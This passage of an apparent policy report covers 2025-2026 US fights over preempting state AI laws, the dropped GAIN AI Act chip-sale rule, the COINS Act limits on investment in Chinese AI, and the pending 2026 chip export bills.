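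It is uncertain whether this was the task force's work. The law firm Jenner & Block points out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the announcement by the Justice Department (2026) does not mention the task force. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex but exempted efforts to increase diversity. The department did not raise the law's possible effects on other states, although interstate commerce is the first legal ground the order lists. An equal-protection argument would be of little use against a law that requires companies to publish safety plans or report accidents.

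No court ruled on the argument. Colorado replaced the law on May 14 with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. State lawmakers had been trying to amend and delay the original before the federal government stepped in, so the lawsuit was at most part of the reason they replaced it.

The administration was slower with the order's other instructions.

| Instruction in the order | Due in 2026 | What happened |
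|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10 | Attorney General created it on January 9 |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Commerce Department had published no list when Jenner & Block wrote about the April 24 filing |
| Set terms for denying leftover broadband money to the listed states | March 11 | No sign by mid-June that any state had lost money |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft on July 1 |
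| Recommend a preemption law to Congress | No date | White House released a framework on March 20 |

The missing list delayed more than one of these steps. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard only after the list came out, and the broadband penalty applies to states whose laws are on it. The penalty could affect a large sum, since states and territories expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for their broadband networks.

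The Federal Trade Commission's draft suggests that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then, Colorado had repealed the law the draft used as its example, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

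Without waiting for the courts, state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story also said there was no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law, but this overlooks the Colorado case.

### From a ban to a minimum standard

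The proposals in Congress became narrower. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits.

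The draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and it would have moved the main duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's safety laws to the federal level. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, said this would turn a floor into a ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

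The sponsors narrowed the June draft after seven weeks of comments. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but backed the new bill, according to *ICYMI*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This endorsement, publicized by a sponsor, doesn't prove broad support, but it shows that at least one critic objected to the scope of preemption and could accept a narrower version.

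On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a further revision that would use "floor preemption," meaning federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. If the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could keep a 72-hour deadline but not a 30-day one. This answers Carson's objection about a ceiling. But companies would lose much of what they wanted in 2025, because they would still have to follow the stricter state laws. Lawmakers would also have to decide who judges whether a state law is more protective, and that judgment is harder when two laws protect people in different ways.

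No AI safety bill had enough support to pass in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thune and Cruz were working on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Trump had asked for a federal standard a year earlier, but now wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That makes a deal harder, because Democrats are unlikely to give up state rules without federal ones. Also in September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

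Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict.

There is no sign that Republicans tried to put preemption into the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's main attempts to override state laws listed only executive actions. Republicans could still have tried privately, since the 2025 proposal never appeared in either chamber's bill.

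## Why was the chip-sale rule dropped while limits on investment in Chinese AI became law?

The GAIN AI Act would have obstructed chip sales the Trump administration wanted, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied hard against it. The COINS Act wrote into law a program the Treasury Department was already running. Both measures were aimed at China, so hostility to China cannot explain why only one survived.

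### What a chipmaker would have had to certify

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate defense bill on September 2, 2025. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) classifies chips mainly by two measures. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. A chip is "advanced" if it has a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

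A chip also qualified if it moved data fast enough, for instance with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second. This test mattered because Nvidia had designed the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, to stay under earlier limits. The H20 narrowly misses both processing tests, with a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, but its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second would have brought it under the rule.

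Exporters would have needed a license to ship advanced chips anywhere except to listed groups of mostly friendly countries. For countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, China among them, and for countries hosting or planning to host those countries' military or intelligence facilities, the seller also had to certify that it:

- had offered the chips to American buyers on the same terms for at least 15 business days, and had given preference to those who asked
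- had no backlog of American requests for the same or a "comparable" chip
- did not expect the sale to create a backlog or reduce production capacity for Americans
- was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Without the certification, the Commerce Department had to refuse the license.

Suppose a chipmaker agrees to sell 10,000 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai while a university in Ohio is waiting for 500 of the same model. The chipmaker posts the price and quantity, and the university buys its 500 on those terms. If nobody else in the United States is waiting and the sale would not delay later American orders, the chipmaker can certify this and apply for a license to sell the other 9,500.

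Now suppose the university wants a newer model that the company cannot deliver until spring. The amendment does not define "comparable". If Commerce decides the two models are comparable, the backlog remains and the company cannot certify. Commerce must then refuse a license for all 10,000 chips, even if no American wants them.

The core of the measure changed little as it moved through Congress. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, filed much the same wording as an amendment to the House defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House passed its bill without the amendment.

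The list of countries did change. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* describes one group of about two dozen "countries of concern," including China with Hong Kong and Macau, in the bill the Senate passed in October. Moolenaar then drafted a stand-alone bill, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), whose stated purpose also covers exports to countries of concern.

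### Do sales to China make Americans wait?

To justify the rule, Banks and Warren argued in their amendment that Americans wait many months for the latest chips, and that production for countries such as China uses capacity that would otherwise serve them. ARI, which campaigned for the measure, pointed out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest, were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, according to Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales*. Microsoft also backed the bill. It buys very large quantities of Nvidia's chips, so it stood to gain from a rule that put American customers first.

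A full order book shows that chips were scarce, but not that Chinese orders caused the shortage. Nvidia denied that they did, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist.

Whether chip sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers probably depends on the chip. Nvidia relies on outside manufacturers, and its AI chips compete for the same advanced packaging and high-speed memory. The H20 belongs to an older generation than Blackwell, so ending its production would free some of those inputs, but not enough to make a Blackwell chip for every H20 given up. MacKenzie points out in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that the B30A, which Nvidia was developing for China in the fall of 2025, was a Blackwell design. It would have used much the same production capacity as the chips Americans were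 waiting for. Supporters of the rule therefore had a fairly weak case on the H20, which Washington already let Nvidia sell, and a better one on the B30A, which Nvidia hoped to sell next.

But the certification was broader than the argument for it, because it covered any wait by an American customer, whatever the cause. A jump in demand from American AI companies would have created a backlog and blocked sales to China, even if those sales had delayed nobody.

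The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, objected to this in a letter dated September 5, calling the requirements "impossible to comply with as a practical matter" and warning that they would harm demand for American chips worldwide (SIA 2025). Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) called the measure a price control in effect. That fairly describes one part of it, since an American buyer could take over a deal at the price the foreign buyer had negotiated.

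Brookings also worried about the global market for American chips, because a customer who may lose an order to an American buyer during a three-week wait has a good reason to find another supplier. But many supporters also wanted to sell less to China. The amendment included a nonbinding statement that Commerce should refuse all licenses for chips with a processing score of 4,800 or more, which shows that the sponsors were concerned about more than the shortage.

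### The White House takes Nvidia's side

David Sacks, the White House adviser who later led the push for preemption, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets and had recently agreed to allow some sales to China. The Senate passed the measure anyway, but the House bill had no matching text. Supporters therefore needed the negotiators to accept the measure over the objections of a Republican White House.

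Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in Washington on December 3. He told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would hurt the United States more than the Biden administration's abandoned plan to limit AI chip exports country by country. Four days later, the Armed Services committee leaders released the negotiated defense bill without the act.

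The visit probably mattered less than the months of lobbying before it. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The figure is Banks's own, and it doesn't show how many negotiators the lobbying persuaded.

On December 8, the day after the text came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance and more than three times the level at which Banks and Warren wanted Commerce to refuse licenses. If the defense bill had included the GAIN AI Act, the law Trump signed ten days later would have hindered his decision.

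### From an executive order to the COINS Act

In August 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. His administration was more worried about the expertise and contacts that American investors bring than about their money, since China has plenty of its own. Treasury's rules took effect on January 2, 2025. They ban some deals and require investors to report others within 30 days of closing.

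A later president could have revoked Biden's order without Congress. The COINS Act puts the program into law and expands it. Biden's order named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the list of technologies. Congress authorized $150 million a year to run the expanded program.

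Treasury has 450 days from enactment, until March 13, 2027, to write rules under the act. The 2025 rules apply until new ones replace them. How they apply to an AI system depends on its intended use and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| AI system that the Chinese company develops | Treatment under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
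| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| Designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, with no other ground for a ban | Investor must report |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots, with no other ground for a ban | Investor must report |

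An American venture fund that wants to buy 10 percent of a private AI start-up in Shanghai for $20 million has to look at what the start-up builds. The small stake does not exempt the deal, because the rules cover equity purchases of any size. They do exempt some investments, such as shares traded on a stock exchange.

A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. If the start-up trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, the total is about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and the fund can invest but must report the deal. If the start-up trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the deal is illegal. The deal is also illegal with the smaller model if the start-up intends it for the Chinese military.

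The computing threshold for a ban is high. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same estimate took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the 2025 rules, an American could invest in a company with a similar model and would only have to report the investment, unless there was another ground for a ban. The 2026 act, by contrast, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI.

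### Why the investment limits got through

Earlier attempts to limit investment had failed. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91–6 to add a reporting requirement for investments to its defense bill, but negotiators dropped it when the House and Senate worked out a final version. Patrick McHenry, the Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on particular Chinese companies to rules for whole sectors. In December 2024 negotiators put investment limits into a year-end spending deal, but the limits were dropped after Trump and Elon Musk came out against the deal as a whole.

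By late 2025 McHenry had left Congress, and the new text offered something to both camps by keeping the rules for whole sectors and authorizing the president to sanction companies tied to China's military and surveillance industries. The White House had less reason to object to these limits than to the chip-sale rule, since Trump had said in his February 2025 investment policy that the administration would consider wider limits on investment in Chinese technology.

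The Senate committee responsible for the measure also supported it. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) lists it among the committee's successes in the final text, under the name of an earlier bill, Senator John Cornyn's bipartisan FIGHT China Act. In Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China,' focusing on chips, AI*, the chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, described the defense bill's China measures as a way to "position America for the long run against China." The committee also handles export controls, but SIA complained that the GAIN AI Act had bypassed committee review.

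Investors had also been following Treasury's rules for almost a year, and the cost of wider investment limits would be spread across many funds. The chip rule, by contrast, threatened one very rich company's sales in a market it was trying to win back.

### The chip bills of 2026

In 2026 lawmakers turned to three bills that restrict sales more directly. Faisal describes them as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers.
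- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

These bills went through more of the normal process than the GAIN AI Act did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of all three, and in July the Senate's managers planned to include them in a package of changes to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Beijing protested that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

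House members also drafted versions that addressed some of the industry's complaints. Representative Brian Mast's amendment, published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026), excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Representative Bill Huizenga's amendment on chip tracking, also published by the House Rules Committee (2026), requires Commerce to consult industry and technical experts.

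The House passed its defense bill in July by only 216–212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill apparently did not include the three chip bills. In late August, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action were still pressing House leaders to pass them (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

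Scott endorsed the bills for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that only Scott's approval was still needed. If so, the bills have cleared the obstacle that stopped the GAIN AI Act, though the leaders can change their minds until they publish a text.

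Later that day Scott chaired a hearing on chip smuggling at which Huang testified. Huang said he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). His position on export legislation also appeared to have changed. Banks recalled Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked him, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

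Nvidia has less to lose than it did a year earlier. It has stopped selling licensed H200 chips and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter. It has also begun adopting part of what the Chip Security Act would require. On November 30 it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips for US government audits.

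The White House had not publicly taken a side on the three bills by early December. Senator Jim Banks presents the AI Overwatch Act as writing Trump's own restrictions into law, in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That reasonably describes the ban on Blackwell-class chips, since the administration already withholds the most advanced ones and allows H200 sales case by case. The 30-day review is more likely to cause conflict, because it would let Congress challenge licenses the administration wants to grant. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

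The negotiated text for fiscal 2027 did not appear to be public by December 5. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed only documents on the House bill, H.R. 8800, though Faisal cites a Bloomberg report that the full package could come out within days. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act to require ASML and similar companies to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work.
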